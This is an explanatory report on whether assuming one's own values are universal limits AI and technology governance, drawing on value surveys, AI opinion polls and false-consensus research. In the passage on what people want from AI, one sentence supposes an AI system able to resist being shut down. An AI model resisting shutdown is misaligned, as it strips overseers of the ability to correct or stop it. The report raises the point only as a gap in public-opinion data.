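# Whether the assumption that one's own values are universal limits technology governance across civilisations

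## What does it mean to treat one's own values as universal?

International technology governance is the set of rules, standards and understandings through which governments, and often companies and researchers, try to steer a technology whose effects cross borders. Nuclear weapons and the internet are older examples, and artificial intelligence is the latest major one. The people who write these rules bring ideas about what a technology is for, what it may do to a person and who should control it. Philosophers, human rights lawyers and diplomats have long argued over what happens when rule-makers treat those ideas as universal. Some think that certain values are universal and that governments should speak up for them. Others think that values described as universal are really one culture's outlook. Still others doubt that values matter much compared with power and interest.

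### Scope, acceptance and justification

Much of the argument depends on what "universal" means, and the word has three senses. A value is universal in scope when those who hold it mean it to apply to everyone, whether or not everyone accepts it. It is universal in acceptance when people in every society hold it. It is universal in justification when someone could defend it to everyone with reasons they could accept.

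Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and no employee looks at the file. Many lawyers and officials believe that people must be able to contest a machine's decision about them. Taken as a claim about whom the principle covers, this applies to an applicant in Lagos or Chengdu as much as one in Lyon. No survey of opinion could refute it, because it concerns how banks ought to treat people. The political scientist Jack Donnelly (2006) treats human rights the same way in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights (Revised)*. He argues that everyone has them, but that whether a person enjoys them depends largely on where they live.

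Whether people elsewhere accept a value is an empirical question, and here the evidence is mixed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows some fully automated decisions, for instance with the person's consent, but the company must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. China has a provision that looks similar. Under Article 24 of the National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), people may ask for clarification of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and may refuse a decision made by a machine alone. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. Under the transparency principle in its *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, people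 adversely affected by a system should get the information they need to challenge its output. The OECD records that in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Saudi Arabia, welcomed AI principles that derive from the OECD text.

These governments agree on a good deal in law, but a statute is poor evidence of what the people living under it believe. The two laws also differ, because Article 24 has no express right to contest a decision, that is, to argue that it was wrong. Refusing a decision means asking for another decision-maker. Europeans still argue over the point. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission presented in November 2025, included a proposal to weaken the GDPR's article on automated decisions. According to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, the proposal no longer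 appeared in a draft compromise among member states. The wider changes to data law were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

A value is universal in justification if everyone has some reason to accept it, even if most people have never thought about it. The reasons can differ. A liberal may think that a person is owed an answer by another person, while an official who dismisses individual rights may still care that lending software makes mistakes and that the applicant is often the one who can spot them.

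The economist Amartya Sen uses "universal" in this sense in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999). He argues that if a universal value needed everyone's consent, there might be none, since somebody has objected to everything, even motherhood. He counts a value as universal if people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable. In Sen's example, Gandhi called non-violence a universal value without supposing that people everywhere already lived by it.

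The universality assumption is the habit of treating a value that one thinks applies to everyone as one that everyone already holds or would readily accept. People may infer this directly from the belief that the value applies to everyone, or they may first infer that it can be justified to everyone and then expect others to accept it once someone explains the reasons. For example, a drafter who believes that a borrower in Chengdu ought to be able to contest a bank's decision may assume that Chinese officials believe it too, or that they would sign after a good briefing. Neither conclusion follows, because people can have an excellent reason to accept something and still reject it for decades.

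The assumption is sometimes true, but the people who make it have not checked. Sen noted that by the end of the twentieth century people commonly presumed that a country without democracy would approve of democracy once it had it, and he looked for evidence. He pointed to the Indian election that followed the "emergency" of the mid-1970s, in which one of the poorest electorates in the world voted against a government that had suspended basic civil rights. One election cannot show what people everywhere want, but it is the right kind of evidence for the claim.

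Some critics also make the reverse inference, which is no better: they observe that many people reject a value and conclude that it cannot apply to them. Moral relativists, who hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint, need a separate argument for that conclusion. It is also unclear how much depends on the word "universal". Goodhart's *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a reply to Donnelly, identifies as a mere assumption the idea that the case for human rights would be badly weakened if they were not universal.

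### Values, interests and concepts

Negotiators can misjudge each other's interests and concepts as well as each other's values. A value is something a party thinks good or right. An interest is what it stands to gain or lose. A concept is an idea it uses to sort the world, such as "harm", "decision" or "person". A framework is a set of values and concepts that people use to describe and judge a technology, such as "individual rights" or "risk management".

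In the bank loan example, a finance ministry may sincerely think that borrowers deserve a hearing and still have an interest in keeping hearings few, since each one takes up a bank employee's time. A foreign negotiator who hears the ministry praise fairness, and therefore counts on its vote for strong appeal rights, has wrongly inferred the ministry's interests from its values. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that two governments share no interests because they agree on almost no moral questions, when both may stand to lose from the same accident.

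Mistakes about concepts are harder to notice because both parties use the same word. Columbia University's *Preamble section 7*, a commentary on human rights, finds that virtually all cultures seem to accept due process in legal punishment but differ profoundly over what it consists of. In *Universal Human Rights in Theory and Practice* (2003), Donnelly likewise claims a consensus on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights only for its abstract statements, such as the right to work, and not for any detailed reading of them. In AI ethics, Younas (2025) suggests in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that people may reach "fairness" through equity in a Western rights tradition, social harmony in a Confucian one and divine justice in an Islamic one. Younas takes the recurrence of such words across more than 100 AI ethics documents as a sign of deep convergence. This inference seems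 too quick, because one would expect shared keywords whether or not the underlying ideas match.

Well-meaning people can make the same mistake when they describe other societies in their own terms and treat the result as common ground. Donnelly discusses scholars who, out of respect, credit traditional African, Asian or Islamic societies with human rights of their own. He replies that many of those societies did limit their rulers, but through divine command, custom or the threat of revolt. He understands a human right as an equal and inalienable claim that any individual can make against the state, and argues that no society had a widely endorsed idea of such rights before the seventeenth century.

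### Civilisation as a unit

Writers who ask whose values are being treated as universal often divide the world into civilisations, meaning large, long-lived cultural groupings. The political scientist Samuel Huntington popularised the current use of the term in a 1993 *Foreign Affairs* article, the centrepiece of *The Clash at 20*, by Rose, Huntington and colleagues. He defined a civilisation as the broadest cultural identity people have short of being human. Villages in northern and southern Italy differ but share an Italian culture, and Italians and Germans share a European one. He thought no wider culture joins Westerners to Arabs or Chinese. He listed Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox and Latin American civilisations, and possibly an African one.

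Huntington expected the main conflicts after the Cold War to be between civilisations. Their members disagree about the individual and the group, liberty and authority, and rights and responsibilities. He thought these differences, which had developed over centuries, were harder to compromise on than political or economic ones. The article is still widely taught at universities. H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history, cites a count of 4,317 syllabuses that include it, slightly more than the number that include *Hamlet*.

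Sen has been the most persistent critic of dividing people by civilisation. Sen (2001), in *A World Not Neatly Divided*, called civilisational categories "crude and inconsistent" and noted that people also classify themselves by class, language, politics and occupation. In a later essay, excerpted by Stanford CIS (2006), he added that these categories overlook the variety within civilisations and the influence civilisations have had on one another. His 1999 article gives examples of this variety. The Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions in favour of tolerance carved in the third century BC. Confucius advised a man serving a prince to tell him the truth even if it offended him. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides fled an intolerant Europe for Cairo. Anyone who wants ancient authority for discipline and order can find it in Plato.

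Civilisations also change. Donnelly argues that nothing in classical or medieval Europe inclined it towards equal individual rights, and that medieval Christians would have found the idea abominable. In his view, rights arose when markets and bureaucratic states broke up older communities and left individuals exposed, and they are now useful wherever such markets and states exist. If he is right, calling human rights a "Western value" confuses where the idea appeared with the conditions that produced it.

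Huntington had already conceded some of this. He wrote that civilisations blend and overlap and that their boundaries change, but he insisted that the lines between them are real even if seldom sharp. Sen's objection does not rule out average differences between regions, which surveys can measure. It does count against the more common practice of assuming that a Chinese engineer or an Indian minister must want certain things because of the civilisation they are assigned to. This report uses the word "civilisation" because the debate does, although the term is crude.

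### How the assumption could limit governance

Governments, rather than civilisations, sign agreements, and they can choose from several forms. Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. They include Japan and Uruguay, so they span several of Huntington's civilisations, but China, India and every African state are absent. Standards are technical specifications, such as how to test a system, and companies often follow them even when no law requires it. Declarations, such as the G20's principles, state common aims but bind nobody. Bilateral talks can be narrower and quicker, as with the AI dialogue that the United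 States and China agreed to in 2026.

AI safety cooperation is joint work by states, companies or researchers to prevent serious accidents with advanced AI, its misuse, or loss of human control over it. It includes more technical work. For example, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary on exchanging methods for testing models before release and on a channel for warnings about serious incidents.

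The universality assumption could do harm in any of these settings, most simply by causing negotiators to misread the other side. Negotiators who assume that the other side wants what they want will predict its behaviour badly. A European negotiator who took Article 24 of the Chinese law for a copy of the GDPR might overlook the article's opening paragraph, which forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and could then misjudge which parts of a joint text Chinese officials would fight for.

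The assumption could also provoke rejection. A government may refuse a text it had no part in drafting because others present it as the common values of humanity, even if it could accept every clause. People on opposite sides of the argument over universal values have seen this danger. Rose, who edited *Foreign Affairs* when the anniversary collection came out in 2013, counted humility among Huntington's main policy prescriptions, meaning that the United States should not push its culture on others because misunderstanding could lead to conflict. Donnelly, a defender of universal rights since the 1980s, complained in 2006 that American foreign policy was invoking "universal" values in an ideological war that flouted international law.

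Treating one's own values as universal can also keep negotiators from proposing agreements that both sides would accept. European and Chinese officials might both accept a rule that an employee must review a refused loan if the applicant asks. But they might never reach that agreement if one side insists that the text first affirm an individual right to contest the decision, because it assumes everyone already believes in that right.

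These harms would leave different kinds of evidence. Misreading should show up as failed forecasts in memos and memoirs. Rejection should show up when governments object to a text's wording or authorship while passing similar rules at home. A missed bargain is the hardest to document because it requires evidence that both sides would have accepted a deal that never existed. All three harms can occur even if the value itself is sound. A negotiator who is right about what banks owe their customers, for example, can still misjudge the other negotiators.

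Many students of international politics would reply that this greatly overstates the role of values. They argue that states hold back from agreements because they want an advantage or fear a rival's, and would do so even if every diplomat understood every other perfectly. Both the conflict and the cooperation between the US and China over AI can be explained this way, without a theory of culture. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that Washington had accused Chinese entities of stealing technology on an industrial scale, that Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI product, and that the two had still agreed to talk. Before the summit that produced the agreement, analysts had named autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons as worries that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump shared.

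The Council of Europe convention offers the same camp some support. Its signatories profess a shared commitment to human rights and democracy, yet by June 2026, 21 months after the first signatures, only the European Union had ratified it. This is weak evidence because ratification is usually slow, but shared values alone are clearly not enough to get a treaty ratified.

Still, interests and values are hard to separate. A government that ranks public order above open debate will see an uncensored chatbot as a loss where another would see a gain, so its interests depend partly on its values. A state can also misjudge its rival's interests while pursuing its own. The two explanations are easiest to distinguish when interests overlap but the parties still fail to agree. The universality assumption contributed to the failure if a more accurate understanding of the other side's values would have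 saved the deal, but if both sides already understood each other well, the failure had another cause.

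## How much do values differ between societies?

A negotiator who assumes that others share her values is wrong only to the extent that their values differ from hers. Researchers have studied what people accept using questionnaires, ethnographers' field reports and an online game about car crashes. People in most countries are much alike on broad principles. They differ a good deal more on sex and religion, and the gap between rich Western countries and the rest on several questions of personal freedom has grown since 1981.

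### A common ranking of broad values

Much of the evidence comes from a questionnaire designed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents rate how much each of 56 or 57 values, such as equality, wealth or obedience, guides their own life, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz sorts most of these values into ten types by the goal behind them. Benevolence, for instance, covers helpfulness and loyalty towards people one is close to. Universalism covers social justice and concern for outsiders, and self-direction covers freedom and creativity.

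*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared answers about values from 63 nations. The data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 students in 54. In the 13 national samples, benevolence came first on average. Self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and, last, power. Teachers and students produced almost the same order.

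An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's ratings with the average of all the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 that they are unrelated. The mean was .92 for the 13 national samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. By region, the mean correlations with the worldwide average were:

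| Region | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | .94 | .95 |
| North America | .95 | .93 |
| Western Europe | .91 | .93 |
| Middle East | .91 | .93 |
| Eastern Europe | .89 | .93 |
| Oceania | .95 | .89 |
| East Asia | .89 | .86 |
| Africa | .80 | .73 |

These figures don't suggest that East Asian or Middle Eastern priorities are opposed to Western ones. The black African samples are the exception. In every one, the average person put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Some of these samples gave unreliable data, perhaps because many people find it odd to rate abstract words on a nine-point scale. But results across the African samples were very similar (.92 for teachers and .94 for students), which random error would not produce. The common ranking is therefore very widespread but not universal.

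Some of the 13 national samples are also too narrow to represent their countries. The Chinese sample consists of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African one consists of employed whites in a single town. India and the United States are missing. The teacher and student samples cover far more countries, but teachers and students have more schooling than most of their compatriots, and schooling may make people more alike.

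Two groups' values can correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter. The values of teachers and students, each taken as one worldwide group, correlate at .93, yet the groups differ significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers care more about security and tradition, while students care more about pleasure and achievement.

### Variation between countries and within them

The ranking describes the average person in each country. It does not show how much one learns about an individual's values from knowing where that individual lives. For this, researchers split the variance of people's answers (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part that lies between countries and a part that lies among people within each country:

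share between countries = between-country variance ÷ total variance

The share would be 100% if answers differed between countries but not within them, and zero if every country had the same average.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three data sets that measured values in different ways: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and representative samples from 62 countries (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values appeared to be shared within cultures and to differ between them. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite that work as showing that country explained, on average, only 2–12%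 of the variance in people's values.

Suppose that the total variance in values is 1, with 0.1 of it between countries and 0.9 within them. The expected squared difference between two randomly chosen people is twice the variance that separates them. Two people from the same country are separated only by the within-country variance, so their expected squared difference is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Two people from different countries are separated by both parts, so theirs is 2 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 2.0. Someone who assumed that everyone shared her values would therefore be almost as wrong about her compatriots as about foreigners.

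Differences between countries still matter, because governments answer to majorities and coalitions, and a modest difference in averages can tip a majority. For example, assuming the same 10% share and bell-shaped distributions, about 63% of people will score above the world average in a country whose own average is a typical distance above it. In a country whose average is equally far below, about 37% will. A referendum could therefore go opposite ways in the two countries even though their populations largely overlap.

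The share also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) applies the same formula to 243 questions from the latest round of the World Values Survey, which has polled national populations since 1981. This round covered 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for 31% of the variance on sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on perceptions of science and technology. At 31%, the expected squared difference would be 1.38 for two people from the same country and 2.0 for two people from different countries, so the gap is no longer small. But most of the disagreement in every domain was within countries.

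### Have values moved apart?

Many social scientists once expected trade, television and rising incomes to spread liberal values everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to the 40 values questions asked in every round on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average. They then measured how widely the averages were spread in each round.

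The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on whether certain acts are ever justifiable and on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first round and the last, the standard deviation of country averages rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for childhood obedience. The proportion of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

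Pakistan is not typical in this respect. On the seven questions on which answers diverged most, average answers in Africa and Asia changed little, while those in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive. A Western official who assumed in 2020 that the rest of the world shared her views on divorce would have been more mistaken than her predecessor in 1981, mainly because her own society had changed.

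Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Income per head in both Hong Kong and Canada roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap between them widened by half. Meanwhile, the values of neighbouring countries became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev see some support in these trends for Huntington's prediction that cultural divisions would revive after the Cold War, although income remained the best predictor of which countries held similar values.

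The divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but showed no significant change in divergence after that. The result also holds only for these 40 questions. The seven with the largest changes concern sex, marriage, death and obedience, and none is about how a government should handle dangerous technology.

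The psychologist Patricia Greenfield (2013) argued that cities, the internet and mass schooling make people within a country more varied and countries more alike. Her argument implies that Fischer and Schwartz would probably have found larger national differences some decades earlier. Data since 1981 do not support this pattern, because country averages moved apart and Jackson and Medvedev found no general rise in disagreement within countries. Greenfield could still be right about the longer run, because most of the world's move to cities and schools began before the World Values Survey did.

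### Do people agree on values and differ in applying them?

Diplomats and ethicists often say that people everywhere hold the same abstract values and differ only in how they rank and apply them. The evidence supports parts of this claim, which is attractive because it would make most moral conflict look negotiable.

The best evidence that societies agree on values in the abstract comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole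 openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others. Since the accounts cover small societies on every inhabited continent, contact with Western ideas cannot easily explain the agreement. But the researchers recorded only whether people approved of each behaviour. Almost anyone can approve of both loyalty to relatives and fair division, but the two can conflict, for example when an official has a job to give and a cousin wants it.

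Societies rank values more similarly than is commonly claimed. Schwartz and Bardi found that societies outside Africa largely shared the same order of the ten broad types of value. Countries may still weigh two particular values differently when they conflict. The best-known attempt to measure this is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which asked visitors to a website to choose who dies when a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

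The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into a Western group, an Eastern group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern group made up largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, and people in the Southern group had a weaker preference than others for saving humans over pets. Visitors from more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger number.

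These findings describe visitors to a website, many of them young men, rather than national populations. The experiment also forced respondents to choose between the two sides. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, many did, including when the sides differed in sex or social status. A regulator who took the original results as a popular mandate for cars that rank pedestrians would have misread at least some of the public. The experiment is stronger evidence of regional differences in how people weigh the same considerations than of what any country wants from its cars.

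Societies also differ in how they apply the same values, although the studies of this are smaller. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a given value mattered. For protecting the environment, British participants often answered "recycling". The researchers had expected people in dry north-eastern Brazil to think more readily of saving water. Across the 23 values, they found several meaningful differences between countries and wide variation within each one. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviours to the values behind them, even when only people in another country had thought of those behaviours.

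That second result matters for negotiators because it means that people can usually understand a foreign example of a value once someone gives it, though they may not accept it. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier work in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed equality between men and women less strongly. In Turkey, those who cared more about equality in general were even slightly less likely to favour gender equality. Two delegations could therefore sincerely sign a statement in praise of equality and then disagree about a law based on it.

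People may also differ in what they consider a moral issue. *Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which Westerners were more likely to call harmful acts immoral, whereas Chinese participants were more likely to use the word for uncivilised acts, such as disrespecting one's parents or making loud noises. The same editorial describes work that divides "fairness" into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (shares in line with each person's contribution). A lending rule could satisfy one of these standards and violate the other.

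People widely agree on broad values and, outside Africa, on roughly how to rank them, but they disagree more as the questions become concrete. Surveys seldom show why. A Pakistani and an Australian who disagree about divorce may rank tradition and freedom differently, or they may rank them the same way but disagree about how divorce affects children. The distinction matters in practice because evidence can change a belief about consequences more easily than it can change a ranking.

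### What people think of AI

Countries divide differently over AI than over divorce. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a polling company's survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI products and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. This split differs from the one between the West and the rest in the values surveys, where South America moved in the same direction as Europe on the moral questions that Jackson and Medvedev studied.

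The regional averages again hide considerable variation. Excitement and nervousness were almost equally common across the 32 countries, and often the same people reported both. Among workers, 68% of Generation Z said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, against 46% of baby boomers. The figure was 70% for people on higher incomes and 54% for those in low-income households. On the environment, 49% thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 39% disagreed. Disagreement was more common in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries.

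People also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual compilation, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, finds that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

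Differences in survey answers about AI need not reflect different views of right and wrong. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) illustrates Southeast Asian optimism with the finding that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but a person can expect profound change and dread it. Even people who are excited may be responding to a growing economy or a good experience with a translation app.

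For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues ran two surveys asking European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people to imagine their ideal AI. They expected people who see themselves as independent of their surroundings to want a tool they control, and people who see themselves as connected to others to want something they can relate to. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it, and were more willing to let it influence them. African Americans' preferences resembled those of both groups.

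Ge and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the African American results show how misleading it would be to speak of a single American view. The surveys were about AI in everyday roles, such as running a home. A person who would like a household assistant to show some initiative may not want an AI system to be able to resist being shut down. Officials who take part in safety talks need to know what people think about resisting shutdown, which these surveys did not measure.

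### The limits of surveys

All these comparisons assume that people in different countries are answering the same question. Schwartz's colleagues had independent translators translate each version of the questionnaire back into the original language to catch errors, and the ranking held up across 39 language versions. This supports the ranking as a whole more than the translation of any single word. The studies of fairness that Wu and colleagues describe found that a standard moral questionnaire did not measure the same things everywhere, with Iran as one example.

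Statisticians test for this problem by checking whether answers to different questions correlate in the same way in each place. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* (2022) reports such tests for a newer version of Schwartz's questionnaire in 49 cultural groups. For almost all values, the questions grouped together similarly and tracked the underlying value equally closely across groups. Comparing averages directly normally requires a stricter condition, that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer wherever they live.

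Differences in how people answer surveys also make societies harder to compare. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some judge themselves against their neighbours, so a fairly obedient person in a very obedient society may report only average obedience. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for the first habit by adjusting every sample to the same overall average. This leaves only relative priorities, so it cannot show whether one nation cares more about all its values than another does. Fischer and Schwartz tested for both habits and concluded that neither explained their results.

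Polls about AI are more prone to bias. They often ask whether people agree with a statement, so people who tend to agree with any statement can appear enthusiastic about AI. Wording also matters. Pew found more concern than excitement while Ipsos found the two nearly equal, though the surveys also covered different sets of countries. Pollsters usually reach people online, so in countries where many people are offline, their samples overrepresent urban and educated people. These biases may explain some of the gap between Asia and Europe, although several surveys by different organisations have found it.

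For treaties, the most serious limit of these surveys is that they sample citizens. The previous section noted that a statute is poor evidence of what the public believes, and the reverse is also true. The officials who negotiate over AI are a small, highly educated group selected by parties and ministries, and no cross-national survey samples them. Jackson and Medvedev note that Russia has presented its invasion of Ukraine as a war against Western values and that Chinese politicians have criticised countries that "forcibly promote" Western democracy and human rights. They add that nobody knows how far governments spread such values deliberately to strengthen national identity. Responses from the 208 factory workers in Shanghai don't show what China's foreign ministry will sign, nor do the ministry's speeches show what those workers care about.

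## Why do people take their own values for everyone's?

People usually guess what others think without checking, and their guesses lean towards their own views. In 1931 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating expected more cheating from other students. Psychologists use the term "projection" for estimating what others think or want from what one thinks or wants oneself. Projection can be a mistake, but it can also be sensible.

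### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two options. In one, a man outside a supermarket reveals that he has filmed a shopper praising the store and asks to use the film in a television advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree thought 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse thought 57% would agree. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose the first option thought 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while students who chose the second thought 48.5% would choose the first.

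Because imaginary choices have no consequences, Ross and colleagues also asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought that 62% of students would do so, while the 32 who refused thought that only 33% would.

These students also judged the character of two supposed earlier participants, one who wore the board and one who didn't. Students who had refused to wear it drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer's personality than about the other person's, while those who had agreed saw little difference. Negotiators with the same habit could take an ordinary disagreement as a sign that the other delegation is stubborn or odd.

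The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so it does not require anyone to believe that everybody agrees with them, or even to overestimate their own side. In another of the stories, students voted on whether to write a term paper alone or in groups of three. Of those asked, 80% preferred to write alone, but they guessed that only 67% would. The 20% who preferred groups guessed that 54% would.

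Assuming that one's own values are universal is therefore a more extreme error than the one Ross and colleagues measured, and people with unusual views can overestimate agreement the most. Western officials may hold such views on questions such as divorce and homosexuality, where a view that is common in Amsterdam may be a minority view worldwide.

Other researchers have found the effect many times. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis that statistically pooled 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. The effect's size depended on how many choices people had to make and whether they estimated others' choices before or after stating their own. *Many Labs 2*, by Klein and colleagues (2018), repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half the samples.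 Only 15 experiments produced a significant result in the original direction. FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists the false consensus effect among them in the replication record of *The "false consensus effect"*.

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly know others who share their background and outlook, and they find it easier to imagine their own choice than the alternative. They also fill in details that a question leaves out. A student who pictures a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket is more likely to agree to appear in the advertisement and to expect others to agree. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last explanation, since the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. "Fairness" and "safety" can be interpreted in many ways, so people probably rely heavily on their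 own views when they estimate support for principles that use such words.

### Projection in Korea and the United States

Psychologists had reasons to expect the effect to be either weaker or stronger in East Asia than in the West. Some research suggests that East Asians pay closer attention to what others do, which ought to make their estimates more accurate. Other research suggests that they care more about being ordinary, which might lead them to see more agreement than there is.

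Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, gave two of the Stanford stories to 49 Korean and 52 European American students. In the supermarket story, Koreans who would agree to the advertisement thought that 71% of their peers would also agree, while those who would refuse thought that 32% would agree. That gap was 39 points, compared with 9 among the Americans. In the term-paper story, the gap was 29 points among the Koreans and 14 among the Americans.

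In a separate study, Choi and Cha asked students about their personal problems, their traits and views, and their political expectations. Americans showed a significant effect on 10 of the 13 questions and Koreans on 11. The effect was larger among Koreans for problems and political expectations, but larger among Americans for traits and views, such as being optimistic or supporting women's liberation.

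With about 50 students per country in each story, the samples are too small to rank the two countries, let alone East and West. But the results are good evidence that projection also happens outside the West, and that a culture that values attention to others doesn't seem to prevent it. Koreans who wanted to write their paper alone guessed that 38% of their peers would prefer a group, when about 63% did.

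### When projection is rational

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that much of the supposed bias is sound reasoning. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue, where every possible mix is equally likely. Before a chip is drawn, the best estimate is that half are blue. Drawing a blue chip makes the mostly blue mixes more likely. For instance, the probability that exactly 80 chips are blue rises from about 0.0099 to 0.0158, because such an urn yields a blue chip 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the average urn. Averaging over all the mixes with their new probabilities gives an estimate of 67% blue.

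The same reasoning applies to opinions. For a large population in which every level of support is equally likely at the outset, it reduces to a simple formula:

estimated share = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Someone who has observed n people, k of whom hold a view, should estimate that (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of all people hold it. Someone who knows only her own mind has observed one person, so she should estimate (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 2/3, if she holds the view and (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 1/3, if she doesn't. Two people who reason perfectly, one who holds the view and one who doesn't, will therefore differ by 33 percentage points, almost twice the average gap in the four Stanford stories.

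People's own opinions should affect their estimates much less once they have other evidence. Suppose both people ask the same 20 others, and 4 of them hold the view. The person who holds it has observed 5 supporters among 21 people and should estimate 6/23, or about 26%. The person who doesn't has observed 4 among 21 and should estimate 5/23, or about 22%, so the gap shrinks to 4 points. Stanford students had met far more than 20 other students, which counts against Dawes's defence, although few can have seen anyone asked to wear a sandwich board.

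Krueger and Clement tested whether people give less weight to their own opinion as evidence accumulates. They described the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students, then asked them to imagine meeting some of its participants by chance, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. After 20 such meetings, students who would have agreed and those who would have refused should have differed by less than 5 points in their estimates of how many participants had agreed, but they differed by about 15. Those who would have refused still thought that only 52% had agreed, when the formula gives just over 90%.

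People also notice projection more readily in others than in themselves. In another of Krueger and Clement's experiments, students learned how one randomly chosen person had answered a question about being hurt by criticism. They expected that person to overestimate how many people shared the answer. When the students revised their own estimates, they still gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the other person's, though each answer came from only one person.

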